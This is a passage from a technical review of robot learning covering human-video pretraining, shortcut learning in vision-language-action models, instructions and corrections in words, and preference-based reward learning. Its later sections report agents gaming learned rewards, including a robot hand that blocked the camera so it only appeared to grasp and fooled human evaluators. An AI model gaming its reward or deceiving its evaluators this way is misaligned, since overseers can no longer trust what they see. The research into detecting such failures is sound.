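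The benefit of video depended on the robot data used in pretraining, the general training before these tasks. Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with models that had seen different shares of the available variety in robot scenes and tasks. Video did not help models that had seen none or a quarter of this variety, but it substantially helped those that had seen three quarters or more. Adding data from other types of robot increased the gains further. On the dresser task, video did not help models that had seen half the variety and may have harmed them. More robot pretraining alone did little for egg sorting, because the robot data never showed sorting, but it enabled the model to learn sorting from the video.

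The researchers also compared video with a similar amount of data from the target robot doing the new tasks. Video was nearly as effective for the eggs and the dresser. For clearing the table, the score was 65% with the target robot's data and 25% with human video alone. (The 63% in the results table came from video and robot data together.) Data from a different robot arm, which took 7.45 hours to collect, also helped with this task, but less than the target robot's data did. Human video therefore had much the same effect as data from a robot with a different body.

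The spice rack and dresser tasks used a policy with two levels. The high level chose the next step and put it into words, and the low level turned those words into movement. Training both levels on video worked better than training only one. When only the high level had learned from video, the low level followed instructions incorrectly. When instructed to pick up a spice bottle, it sometimes picked up one already on the tray, and it sometimes put a necklace in the organiser instead of the jewellery box. When only the low level had learned from video, the high level kept producing the instruction to pick up a spice bottle long after the robot had picked one up, or instructed the robot to put a hair clip on top of the dresser instead of in the organiser.

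In the necklace case, the robot could still move the object but put it in the wrong place. An engineer who saw only the final result might ask for more video of people handling necklaces, even though the robot had failed to connect the instruction to the right box.

### Equal hours of video and robot data

Ma and colleagues compared the two sources at a much larger scale. They pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of egocentric video and another on 5,000 hours of data from various robots. Both were world-action models, which predict upcoming images as well as actions. They then trained each model on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations, 100 for each of 15 tasks, and measured its error in predicting a robot's actions.

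| | Video pretraining | Robot pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings of the 15 tasks | 0.0067 | 0.0071 |
| 25 unseen tasks | 0.0204 | 0.0254 |

Video and robot data performed similarly on familiar tasks, but video gave a 20% lower error on unseen ones. More video kept reducing that error, while more robot data brought no consistent improvement.

However, each hour of video contained more than five times as many trajectories as an hour of robot data, because the robots moved slowly and often stood idle. The 100-hour video dataset had about 45,000 trajectories, and the 100-hour robot dataset had about 8,000.

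The number of trajectories is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. After 100 hours of video, the error on unseen tasks was 0.0234, lower than after 5,000 hours of robot data. If the robot data continued to supply trajectories at the same rate, those 5,000 hours held about 400,000, almost nine times as many as the 100 hours of video. Ma and colleagues favour the explanation that the video was more varied, which is plausible. Another possible reason is that the general video generator both models started from was better prepared for footage of people than of robots.

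In the study's tests on a real two-armed robot, the model pretrained on video succeeded in 92.5% of attempts with familiar objects and 90% with new ones, while the comparison model succeeded in 40% and 0%. But the comparison model had no pretraining on either video or robot data, and neither did the baseline for the 24% lower prediction error in the paper's abstract. These results show that video pretraining is much better than none, but the only evidence that it beats robot pretraining comes from prediction errors on recordings. As the brake light example showed, a policy can predict recordings well and still act badly.

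### Half an hour of each

Wang and colleagues trained HumanEgo on far less data, none of it from robots. With 30 minutes of video per task, it succeeded in an average of 92.5% of attempts at serving bread, restacking cups, watering flowers and turning a crank. They advertise a gain of 41 percentage points over a policy that learned from 30 minutes of remote control, which averaged 51.2%.

The two policies differed in design as well as training data. The one trained on remote-control data used ACT, an established imitation method, while the one trained on video used HumanEgo's own design. That design receives the positions of the hands and objects relative to each other, and during training it also predicts how the objects will move. A fairer comparison trained HumanEgo's design on each kind of data separately for the bread task. It succeeded in 95% of attempts after learning from video and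 65% after learning from remote control. The other three tasks had no such comparison.

Matching by time again favours the faster channel. A video demonstration took about 40 seconds and a remote-control one about 60, so 30 minutes should yield about 45 video demonstrations and 30 remote-control ones. The paper's appendix gives about 45 for both, which doesn't fit the stated times. Video therefore won with either the same number of demonstrations, if the appendix is right, or 50% more, if the times are right. The video demonstrations also covered more varied object positions, and the trials started with the bread in random places.

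The team then replaced the remote-control data with video in steps, keeping the total at 30 minutes. Success rose from 65% to 72.5%, 77.5%, 90% and then 95%. This is a good argument for filming when someone has half an hour to collect data for this task, but it doesn't show that a robot learns more from a single filmed demonstration than from a single one recorded on the robot.

### Is it the video or the variety?

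When the tasks and the amount of data are similar, video has no clear advantage. In *TouchBridge* (2026), policies that learned from 60 human demonstrations per task succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 77.5% for policies that learned from 60 remote-control demonstrations. Each human demonstration took 11.7 seconds to collect, while each remote-control demonstration took 81.7 seconds. When Kareer and colleagues compared video with data from the target robot, the two were nearly tied twice, and video did much worse once. The advantage of video seems to come mainly from the number and range of situations that people can film.

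An experiment in *Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters which situations the demonstrations cover. A robot trained on 300 robot demonstrations of putting objects in a basket succeeded 60% of the time with familiar objects but only 10% with new ones. Adding human demonstrations with new objects raised its success rate with new objects to 60%. Adding human demonstrations from new surroundings helped less, raising its success rate in new surroundings from zero to only 20%. The researchers didn't collect robot demonstrations in the same new conditions, so the experiment shows that covering those conditions helps, but not whether human video helps more than demonstrations recorded by remote-controlling the robot.

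Increasing variety alone helps less reliably. Yuan and colleagues found that pretraining on a single video dataset gave 2.8 to 5.7 times the wrist error of pretraining on a mixture with a similar amount of video, but the two conditions also differed in robot supervision, so the gap can't be attributed to variety alone. When Sun and colleagues increased the number of filmed tasks from 500 to 6,000, and the hours along with it, their model got better at generalising but worse at precise work. With equal hours, staying with the 500 most common tasks was better on several measures. *Ego Guidance* (2026) found no consistent gain from varying the range of scenes, objects or interactions while keeping the number of clips fixed, though adding more hours did help.

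According to *HubEgo-100K* (2026), no controlled study of pretraining on egocentric video has varied the number of people filmed while keeping the hours of video fixed. It is therefore unclear how much one person's habits, such as always starting with the left-hand plate, carry over into a policy, and how many people it takes to dilute them.

Most methods still need some data from the robot. In *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026), adding human video to robot data raised success rates by an average of 20 percentage points, but policies that learned only from human data succeeded only about 20% of the time. Grasping accounted for 44% of failures. Sun and colleagues' cloth-folding robot did well with 100 robot demonstrations and 500 human ones, but not when they cut the robot demonstrations to 20. Those 20 were enough after broader training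 on many other human tasks and about 90 hours of robot data. HumanEgo needs no robot data because its designers supply the geometry of the hand and gripper, but it has worked only with two-fingered grippers.

### Cues that only video contains

Video can also introduce a spurious cue, the human body, that the robot's own recordings don't contain. In the egg study, every recording of sorting showed human hands, while recordings of the robot showed it packing eggs without regard to colour. A policy could fit all of this data by sorting only when human hands are in view, in which case the robot would never sort.

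Kareer and colleagues plotted the model's internal representations, and the results are consistent with this explanation. Without robot pretraining, human and robot scenes formed separate groups, as if the model had learned two unrelated tasks. As pretraining became more varied, the groups overlapped more and the benefit of video grew. This is only a correlation, and a two-dimensional plot can distort the distances between representations.

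*Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs* (2026) provides more direct evidence, because its training method brings human and robot representations closer together. The method reduced a measure of the gap between them from 3.81 to 1.53. Scores rose from 43.3 to 51.8 for handling objects seen only in human data, and from 49.7 to 62.7 for skills seen only in human data. Training on video does not always produce separate representations, however. In *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026), a model pretrained on human video represented robot scenes in nearly the same way as a model pretrained on robot data, although its pretraining data included no robots.

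Engineers can also hide the cue by editing the training images. *MimicDroid* (2025) blanks out random patches so that the policy relies less on human appearance. Wang and colleagues erase the person's arm and draw a gripper in its place. Their tests on the flower-watering task suggest that appearance is only part of the problem, and that the policy's main difficulty is working out positions from flat images. A policy that received only unedited human video succeeded in 7.5% of attempts. Editing the images raised this to 20%, and training on images of the robot itself raised it to 32.5%. Adding the relative positions of hands and objects to the unedited video raised success to 85%, and editing the images as well raised it to 95%.

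Camera movement is another possible cue. Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026) point out in *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* that a head-mounted camera follows the wearer's attention. If people look towards a plate just before they reach for it, a policy could learn to reach whenever the picture shifts. A robot with a fixed camera would never see that shift. This is a conjecture about policies that use tracked hands, but researchers have found a related problem in methods without hand tracking.

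Latent action methods compress the change between two video frames into a short code, called a latent action, and treat it as the person's action. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, show mathematically that the standard training objective also puts unrelated background changes into the code. For example, the code for lifting a plate can include someone walking past behind the table. *Decoupling Intention from Trajectory* (2026) adds that camera motion has the same effect, and that the code may store the next image instead of what changed. In *ConLA* (2026), latent actions that an earlier method extracted from human video mostly reflected the scene's appearance. A method designed to isolate the motion raised the average score from 32.3 to 48.2. Lee and colleagues also prove that training with some real action labels makes the codes more consistent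 across backgrounds.

Selecting the right footage can also help. In *Ego Guidance*, the model learned from video without action labels by predicting what the scene would look like a moment later. Adding unfiltered everyday video to the robot data made the policy worse. Keeping only clips with a steady camera brought at most a small improvement over robot data alone. Also requiring a visible hand brought a clear improvement and left about a quarter of the original 3,976 hours.

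## Instructing robots in words

A film of someone sorting eggs shows where each egg goes but not why. Adding the sentence "brown eggs go in the right-hand carton" rules out sorting by size. This sentence describes what matters in the task, but people also give robots instructions and corrections. An instruction, such as "put the plate in the sink", is attached to a demonstration and names the task. A correction, such as "stay farther from the stove", tells the robot how to change something it has just done.

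How words are used in training affects how much a robot can learn from them. Behavioural cloning uses an instruction only to the extent that it helps predict the teacher's actions. Descriptions and corrections can instead serve as evidence about the reward.

### When the picture already gives the task away

Suppose an engineer records 200 demonstrations at two tables. Both tables always hold a plate and a cup.

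| | "Put the plate in the sink" | "Put the cup on the shelf" |
|---|---|---|
| White table | 100 | 0 |
| Wooden table | 0 | 100 |

A policy that looks only at the colour of the table picks the right task in all 200 demonstrations, and so does a policy that follows the instruction. The image already reveals the task, so the words add no information, and the two policies can't be told apart by their training error. If training produces the colour-based policy, the robot will put the cup on the shelf whenever it stands at the wooden table, even if someone asks for the plate. This is the same causal confusion as in the brake light example, because the policy relies on a cue that merely accompanied the right action in the demonstrations.

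If the two empty cells are filled so that each cell has 50 demonstrations, the table predicts the task no better than chance, and only the instruction identifies it. But 20 tasks in 20 rooms would make 400 combinations. A less laborious option is to record a third task, "put the fork in the drawer", 100 times at each table. A policy that relies only on the table then gets at least half of the demonstrations wrong.

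Even with the third task, though, a policy could fit all 400 demonstrations by responding to the word "fork" and otherwise acting on what is on the table. Only an experiment can show whether training produces this shortcut or the general rule.

### Datasets made of islands

Large robot datasets resemble the two tables. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) analysed Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings that different groups made separately. Each of the 27 parts they examined varied far less than the image collections used to train vision models, and the parts hardly overlapped visually. The background can therefore reveal which part a recording belongs to, and with it the likely task. When the researchers told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up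 a Coke can, a task from a different part of the data.

They measure the link between tasks, u, and irrelevant features such as the viewpoint, v, as

link = 2 × I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

where I is the number of bits that the viewpoint reveals about the task, and H is the variety of each, also in bits. The link is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large parts with no tasks or viewpoints in common, this becomes

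link = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the variety of tasks and viewpoints inside the parts, added up. The two tables have no variety inside each part, so C is 0 and the link is 1. If each part had four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C would be 8 and the link would fall to a third. The viewpoint would still reveal which four tasks were possible, but not which of the four the teacher was doing. Adding the fork demonstrations to the two tables reduces the link from 1 to 0.4, and filling all four cells equally reduces it to 0.

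The second formula assumes that tasks and viewpoints vary independently within each part of the data. If they don't, extra variety can do harm. Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave every task its own viewpoint, which split the data into ten separate parts instead of two. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA, dropped to zero in tests that paired tasks with unfamiliar viewpoints.

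Those tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. Each half of the training data had its own range of camera positions and its own object positions, and the researchers swapped these pairings after training. More variety within each half and smaller differences between the halves generally weakened the shortcut. This was also true of π0.5's predecessor, π0, which had already trained on a large amount of robot data. The policies stopped doing the wrong task before they learned to do the right one. More object positions did not help a policy without language input, probably because it had no other sign of which object the teacher wanted.

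Xing and colleagues then trained π0 on a real robot arm with two cameras and two objects, pairing each camera position with one object and its instruction. They tested it with the pairings swapped, and people scored how strongly the robot tended to do the task paired with the camera position in training instead of the one it was told to do.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with swapped pairings |
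|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera position each | 0.6 | 20% |
| Third object added, from both positions | 0 | 75% |
| Artificial images from the other position added | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object acted like the fork, and training did not produce the shortcut. It also brought extra demonstrations, so the additional data may have helped. But the artificial images contained no new robot movements and still removed most of the shortcut, which suggests that breaking the link mattered more. The researchers recommend that people collecting data hold fixed whatever is unimportant or hard to vary, and vary the rest systematically.

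### Reacting to a word without understanding it

A policy can respond to words and still connect them with the wrong thing. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated coffee-making task in which the robot had to pick up one of two objects. Some instructions identified the object by position ("top" or "bottom") and others by colour ("red" or "blue"). Training covered all the objects and locations, but the tests combined instructions and layouts in new ways. For instance, the instruction "red" was paired with an object at the bottom in training, but in the test the red object was at the top. The table shows how often each model grasped the correct object.

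| Model | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so GR00T-N1.6 must have been responding to the words when it got the colours wrong 95% of the time. It seems to have learned "red" as a cue to move down, whatever object was there. Being-H0.5 often took the upper object regardless of the instruction. Testing it only on "top" and "red" would have suggested that it understood both almost perfectly, so a test of this kind has to include the opposite instruction in the same layout.

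π0.5 often stopped early. The researchers suspect that the word called for a downward movement and the image for an upward one, and that the two cancelled out.

The same problem affects the order of steps. In another task, the models learned to pack a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. They succeeded in 40% to 75% of attempts at these familiar sequences, but in 0% to 15% when told to pack fries and then a drink. Every training sequence had started with the burger, and the models tended to start with it in the new sequence too. Every training sequence had also begun with two burgers on the table. When a test began with only one burger, the models skipped it and reached for the fries, as if they had already completed the first step.

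Xu and colleagues also trained π0.5 on a real robot with 100 remote-control demonstrations of putting fruit in a basket. When they moved a piece of fruit to a new place, the robot reached instead for a spot where a different object had been during training.

Standard benchmarks can fail to show the benefit of general training on images, text and robot data. On LIBERO, the researchers' model reached 97% with or without it. On CALVIN, a benchmark that includes a change of surroundings, general training raised the average number of tasks the model completed in a row from 3.7 to 4.1 out of 5.

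### Same demonstrations, different models

Whether a policy ignores instructions depends on the model as well as the training data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on the same two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint. SmolVLA, a small model, hardly ever followed the viewpoint instead of the words. The much larger π0 and π0.5 both did so nearly every time when the viewpoints were far apart. The researchers also replaced the vision-language model that SmolVLA was built on. The version built on PaliGemma followed the viewpoint most often. The version built on Qwen2.5-VL was also prone to it, even though Qwen2.5-VL had the best average score on general image-and-text benchmarks. Neither size nor general ability therefore predicted which model would follow instructions.

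To find out where the shortcut enters, the researchers looked at the numbers inside each model from which it computes its actions. They averaged these numbers for each of the two familiar combinations of task and viewpoint. For a swapped combination, they then calculated

margin = (distance to the task's average − distance to the viewpoint's average) / distance between the averages

If the distances are 3, 1 and 4, the margin is 0.5, and the positive sign means the model is closer to the task that usually goes with that viewpoint. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint gap, the margin closely tracked how often the robot did the wrong task, although it can be calculated without moving the robot. Blocking the flow of information at different depths showed that the image pushed every model examined towards the shortcut in its early layers. In SmolVLA, the words reversed this push in later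 layers, but the reversal was weak or missing in models prone to the shortcut.

Their remedy, task scrubbing, makes the task harder to infer from the image. During training, a small extra network learns to predict the task from the image features, while the part of the model that produces those features learns to make the predictions fail. This keeps changing the visual signs of the task, so the instruction becomes a more consistent guide. The table shows success rates before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs.

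| Model | Success, swapped pairings | Wrong task, swapped pairings | Success, familiar pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

Before scrubbing, SmolVLA never did the wrong task but completed the right one only 10% of the time, so a model can avoid the shortcut and still perform poorly. One of the three π0.5 runs still used the shortcut in about 90% of trials, which the averages don't show.

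In a test on a real robot, the training data had always paired a purple cup and a blue towel in the background with placing the cup on the left, and a green cup on a plain table with placing it on the right. When these pairings were swapped, a SmolVLA variant built on an older vision-language model did the wrong task every time before scrubbing and the right task every time after it.

Gerigk and colleagues chose the scrubbing strength separately for each model and task, partly by checking success on swapped pairings. An engineer using the method doesn't need to record demonstrations of every combination but still has to test some. The experiments also involved only two tasks at a time. A simpler remedy, penalising the model for attending to the image, left π0 doing the wrong task in 68% of swapped trials.

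In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar swapped-viewpoint test with a different remedy. They altered the viewpoint, background and image quality of recordings and trained an encoder to give every version of a clip the same description. The policy then had to predict both the actions and the description of what would happen next. Its success rate rose from 0% to 58%, and the shortcut score fell from 0.73 to 0.05. The improved policy also trained on extra recordings, so the new objective may not account for the whole gain.

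### When telling beats showing

These failures show that training can produce a robot that doesn't use the words it is given, but they don't show that words are a poor way to convey a goal. Experiments in which people teach other people give a better idea of what words can convey to a learner that uses them.

In the teaching game from the first *Show or Tell?* paper, a learner had eight seconds to collect objects whose colour and shape determined their value. All teachers could see the values, but only some could also see the colours and shapes. After each round, the teacher either sent messages or played the same round while the learner watched. The table gives the average final scores of 164 teacher-learner pairs.

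| | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from a teacher who couldn't see the relevant features didn't help. These teachers resorted to phrases such as "top left corner is the best", which are useless once the objects move. Unlike these teachers, a demonstrator doesn't need to know what the learner sees.

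Telling was no better than showing in that game, even when both people saw the same things. In a second *Show or Tell?* paper, from 2023, the objects differed in colour, shape and whether they were filled in, and the rule for which ones were good used one feature or combined several. Among 208 pairs, messages taught the rule more accurately than demonstrations, and the advantage grew with the rule's complexity. A teacher sending messages could write "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", whereas one giving demonstrations could only collect examples, from which learners tended to infer a simpler rule. For instance, if most of the good objects happened to be triangles, a learner might rely on that spurious cue and decide that triangles were good.

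A second experiment, with 284 pairs, confirmed that hiding the features from the teacher harms teaching by message far more than teaching by demonstration. In 1,078 of 1,430 demonstrations, the demonstrators simply collected the highest possible score and made no special effort to teach. For the harder rule, demonstrators found the game easy while their learners found it difficult, so demonstrating had shifted the work of finding the rule to the learner.

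Words can also be too specific. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, distinguish instructions, which name an action, from descriptions, which say how good or bad a feature is. To a tourist picking mushrooms, a guide could say "take the spotted red one" or "spotted mushrooms are tasty". The researchers assume that a helpful guide weighs the patch in front of the tourist against the patches the tourist will visit alone:

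usefulness = (1/H) × benefit now + (1 − 1/H) × average benefit later

H is the total number of patches. Suppose an instruction brings a benefit of 2 in the current patch and nothing later, while a description brings 1 in every patch. The instruction is better when H = 1, the two are equal when H = 2, and the description is twice as useful when H = 4.

The 99 people who played the guide behaved much like this, mostly giving instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. Sumers and colleagues then had simulated learners interpret the 2,772 messages. A learner that also inferred how far ahead the guide was thinking earned an average reward of 0.94 in future patches, compared with 0.79 for one that took every message literally. The inference helped mainly with instructions, because the learner could work out which preferences would lead someone to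 recommend a particular mushroom. VLAs receive mostly instructions, although a robot that will work alone in many kitchens would benefit more from descriptions.

The guides chose their messages from menus, and the simulated learners knew what every word referred to. Real teachers and robots have neither advantage.

### Telling a robot what to ignore

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses verbal descriptions to choose between rewards that are all consistent with the demonstrations. In one example, a robot arm hands someone a mug near a laptop. As in the experiment by Bobu and colleagues, a demonstrated path can avoid both the laptop and the person, and the instruction "stay away from the laptop" specifies which one matters.

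The robot's situation consists of 19 numbers for the positions and angles of the gripper and the things around it. A language model reads the sentence and marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). The researchers then train a reward model on the demonstrations with an added penalty:

penalty = Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

Here r(s) is the reward in situation s, and mⱼ is the mark for number j. Suppose randomly shifting the person's position changes the reward from 5 to 3. The penalty is 0 if the person counts as relevant. If the sentence mentions only the laptop, the penalty is 2, so the reward model learns to ignore the person, even if the person's position correlated closely with the demonstrations.

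In simulation, an earlier method that received the same sentences only as an extra input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. A VLA's instruction differs from a description that constrains the reward in the same way. The researchers also tried deleting the irrelevant numbers. This worked when the marks were correct but did badly with the language model's marks, because one wrong mark removed something the robot needed. The penalty was less sensitive to such errors.

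Two experts then guided a real robot arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. Hwang and colleagues had the robot choose paths using each learned reward and measured how far those paths fell short of the best available ones. The shortfall was 44.8% smaller with the language model's marks than with the earlier method.

Demonstrations can also clarify words. If someone says only "stay away", a language model compares their demonstration with the shortest path to infer what they were avoiding. The model recovered the intended sentence in 76.4% of cases, all of which involved a single wish about a single object. Among the numbers it then marked as relevant, the share that really were relevant rose from 53% to 71%. But the share of relevant numbers that it found fell slightly, from 91% to 88%, and missing one can do harm because the penalty then trains the robot to ignore it.

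The method also assumes that whatever an instruction leaves out is irrelevant. The sentences in the simulation were generated from the true preferences, so they omitted nothing, but a busy person might. Someone who says "stay away from the laptop" probably also wants the mug kept upright but sees no need to mention it. If the language model doesn't mark the mug's angle as relevant, the robot learns to ignore it, even if the mug was kept level in every demonstration.

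### "Farther from the stove"

Corrections in words require less from the teacher, who only has to notice what is wrong with one attempt. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) turns a correction into a preference. The method first trains a model on pairs of robot movements with sentences that describe the difference, such as "move faster". The model represents movements and sentences as lists of numbers in the same space, so adding the numbers for "farther from the stove" to those for a movement gives an imaginary, improved movement. The robot then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to learn a reward that scores the improved movement higher than the original.

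The robot also learns from the corrections the person didn't choose. Someone who tells it to stay farther from the stove could have mentioned speed or height instead, so distance from the stove was probably the more important improvement. A person who can ask for more or less of any of three features has six possible corrections, so their choice carries up to 2.6 bits of information, compared with at most 1 bit for a choice between two movements.

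Ten people taught a robot to fetch a spoon without passing over a pan. Each gave feedback 20 times in words and 20 times by comparing two movements. Over the course of learning, ratings of the robot's best movement were significantly higher with words than with comparisons. Answering in words also took 11.3% less time, including typing, because people watched one movement instead of two. Nine of the ten found words time-efficient, while only one said the same of comparisons. However, eight found comparisons convenient, while six found words convenient.

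The time saved doesn't include the preparation, which required 321 robot movements and 496 sentences for this one kitchen scene. Yang and colleagues also note that their model can handle feedback only about objects that appeared in the preparation data. The robot can't use even a clear correction such as "keep away from the kettle" if there was no kettle in that data.

Variation in people's wording adds another difficulty. In *Generating Language Corrections for Teaching Physical Control Tasks*, Srivastava, Goodman and Sadigh (2023) collected about 2,000 corrections that people wrote for human learners of drawing, parking and body movements. The wording varied more than the mistakes it described. The researchers also point to a trade-off between precision and generality. "Wider grip on the handlebars" tells a cyclist exactly what to change but applies to few other tasks, while "brake sooner"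 also applies to driving a car.

### Words that don't reach the world

Some things are hard to put into words. "Hold the glass gently" doesn't specify how much force to use, and few people could state it in newtons. The second *Show or Tell?* paper points out that teachers of music, dance, sport and surgery still demonstrate a great deal, although these fields have large specialised vocabularies.

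In other cases, the word is clear but the robot can't find what it refers to. Xu and colleagues traced one cause to the small images that robots use to react quickly. In their tests, a compact vision-language model scored 29.5% at finding the objects and places a phrase described when it had detailed images, and 7.5% when it had a single image 224 pixels wide. On a cluttered simulated desk, robot policies meant to clear away rubbish sometimes grasped a computer mouse instead. Rewording the instruction probably wouldn't help a robot that can't tell the mouse from a crumpled napkin.

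## Comparing pairs of behaviours in robots and simulated agents

Many people could watch two attempts at holding a glass and pick the gentler one, though few could say in newtons how gently to hold it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) turned such judgements into a training procedure that much later work builds on.

### From clips to a policy

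The agent starts by moving at random. A program cuts one- or two-second clips from recordings of the agent and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or says that they can't compare them, in which case the program discards the pair. People took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer. The program fits a reward model to all the answers so far, using the Bradley-Terry formula and assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trains the agent to score well on the current reward model, and the program cuts the next clips from the agent's new behaviour.

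With 700 comparisons per task, this procedure nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

A spurious cue can enter at every step. The clips show only what the agent currently does, so if its arm always approaches a plate from the left, "closer to the plate" and "further to the right" explain the person's answers equally well. To find informative pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked about clips on which the models' predictions differed. But if all three models rely on the same cue, their predictions match, and the person never sees the pair that would expose it. In some tasks, choosing pairs this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

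The person can judge only what the clip shows, so the researchers removed the standard robotics tasks' penalty on large motor forces, which are not visible in a video. Two clips may also differ in dozens of ways, so the fitting step can attribute the person's preference to the wrong difference.

Training also went wrong when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, because the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves.

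### A grasp that only looked right

OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), about the same project, describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators rewarded this because they had trouble judging depth. The team fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene as a depth cue.

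The evaluators' judgements were wrong, unlike the driver's actions in the brake light example. Even a reward model that predicted these judgements perfectly could have rewarded the fake grasp. The fix therefore changed what the evaluators could see, not the learning method.

### High scores and poor behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) replaced the human judge with a program that compared attempts using a known true reward, to test whether correct answers are enough to learn that reward. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

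For each task, the researchers recorded 324 attempts by an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in. They compared every attempt with every other, which gave 52,326 pairs. They fitted a reward model to these pairs, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
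| Success after training on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success after training on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward's score for the policy trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward's score for the policy trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher than the other policy under that reward but lower under the true reward. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimized the learned reward successfully, and the problem was the reward. In Feeding, for example, the policy trained on the learned reward scored −27.4 under the true reward, compared with 128.9 for the other policy.

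The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast because the reward model had learned to give a little credit for speed, which was slightly higher in the good attempts in the data. In Feeding, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon in front of the person's face. If position is measured from the mouth, a spoon 10 centimetres in front is at +10 and one 10 centimetres behind is at −10. Lower positions were therefore closer to the mouth in nearly all the recordings, but the learned reward kept rising as the position fell below 0, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head.

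A reward model is reliable only near the data it was fitted to, and the test pairs came from the same kind of data. But training pushes the policy toward whatever behaviour scores highest, even if nothing like it was recorded. If the model wrongly gives such behaviour a high score, the policy moves toward it, so predicted reward can be high while true reward is low.

More data of the same kind helped some tasks much more than others. Increasing the dataset from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in Itch Scratching. In a simulated running task where the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, larger datasets made the learned reward roughly match the true one.

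### Distractors, noise and missing information

In Reacher, the reward model received joint angles and speeds that were irrelevant to the true reward. Removing these distractor features improved the policy drastically, and the policy did worse the more of them Tien and colleagues left in. In Feeding, removing distractor features generally didn't help, because the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward also uses.

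The researchers also simulated four kinds of imperfect judge. One made more mistakes when two attempts were close in quality, one gave less weight to the early part of an attempt, one skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Accuracy on new pairs stayed high, but the policies became much worse, even though the judge that erred on close calls mislabelled only about 3% of pairs. Adding pairs with the same error rate seemed to make the policy worse in these tests, although random mistakes should average out as data accumulates.

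In a separate Feeding experiment, the reward model received no information about where the food was. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward, also without this information, succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the robot could do the task without tracking the food. The failure came from the reward model, which couldn't learn what the task was without knowing where the food was.

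The method failed on the Itch Scratching task even with perfect answers, no distractors and full information. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since its last contact and doesn't press too hard. When the researchers added a single input that recorded whether a scratch had happened, performance rose sharply.

### Inspecting a learned reward

Saliency maps measure how much the predicted reward would change at each moment if each input changed slightly. Tien and colleagues considered them alongside the range of each input, because an input with a weak effect can still matter if it can become very large, as the speed did in Reacher. In Feeding, the effect of the spoon's position should have changed sign as the spoon passed the mouth, but it stayed nearly constant, which shows the error directly.

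Their second tool, the EPIC distance, measures how far apart two reward functions are over a chosen set of situations. In Feeding, a reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward on the training data than one learned from perfect answers (0.136 against 0.165). In the situations that the trained policies reached, the noisy-answer reward was further away (0.164 against 0.130). Someone comparing the two rewards only on the training data would therefore have picked the worse one.

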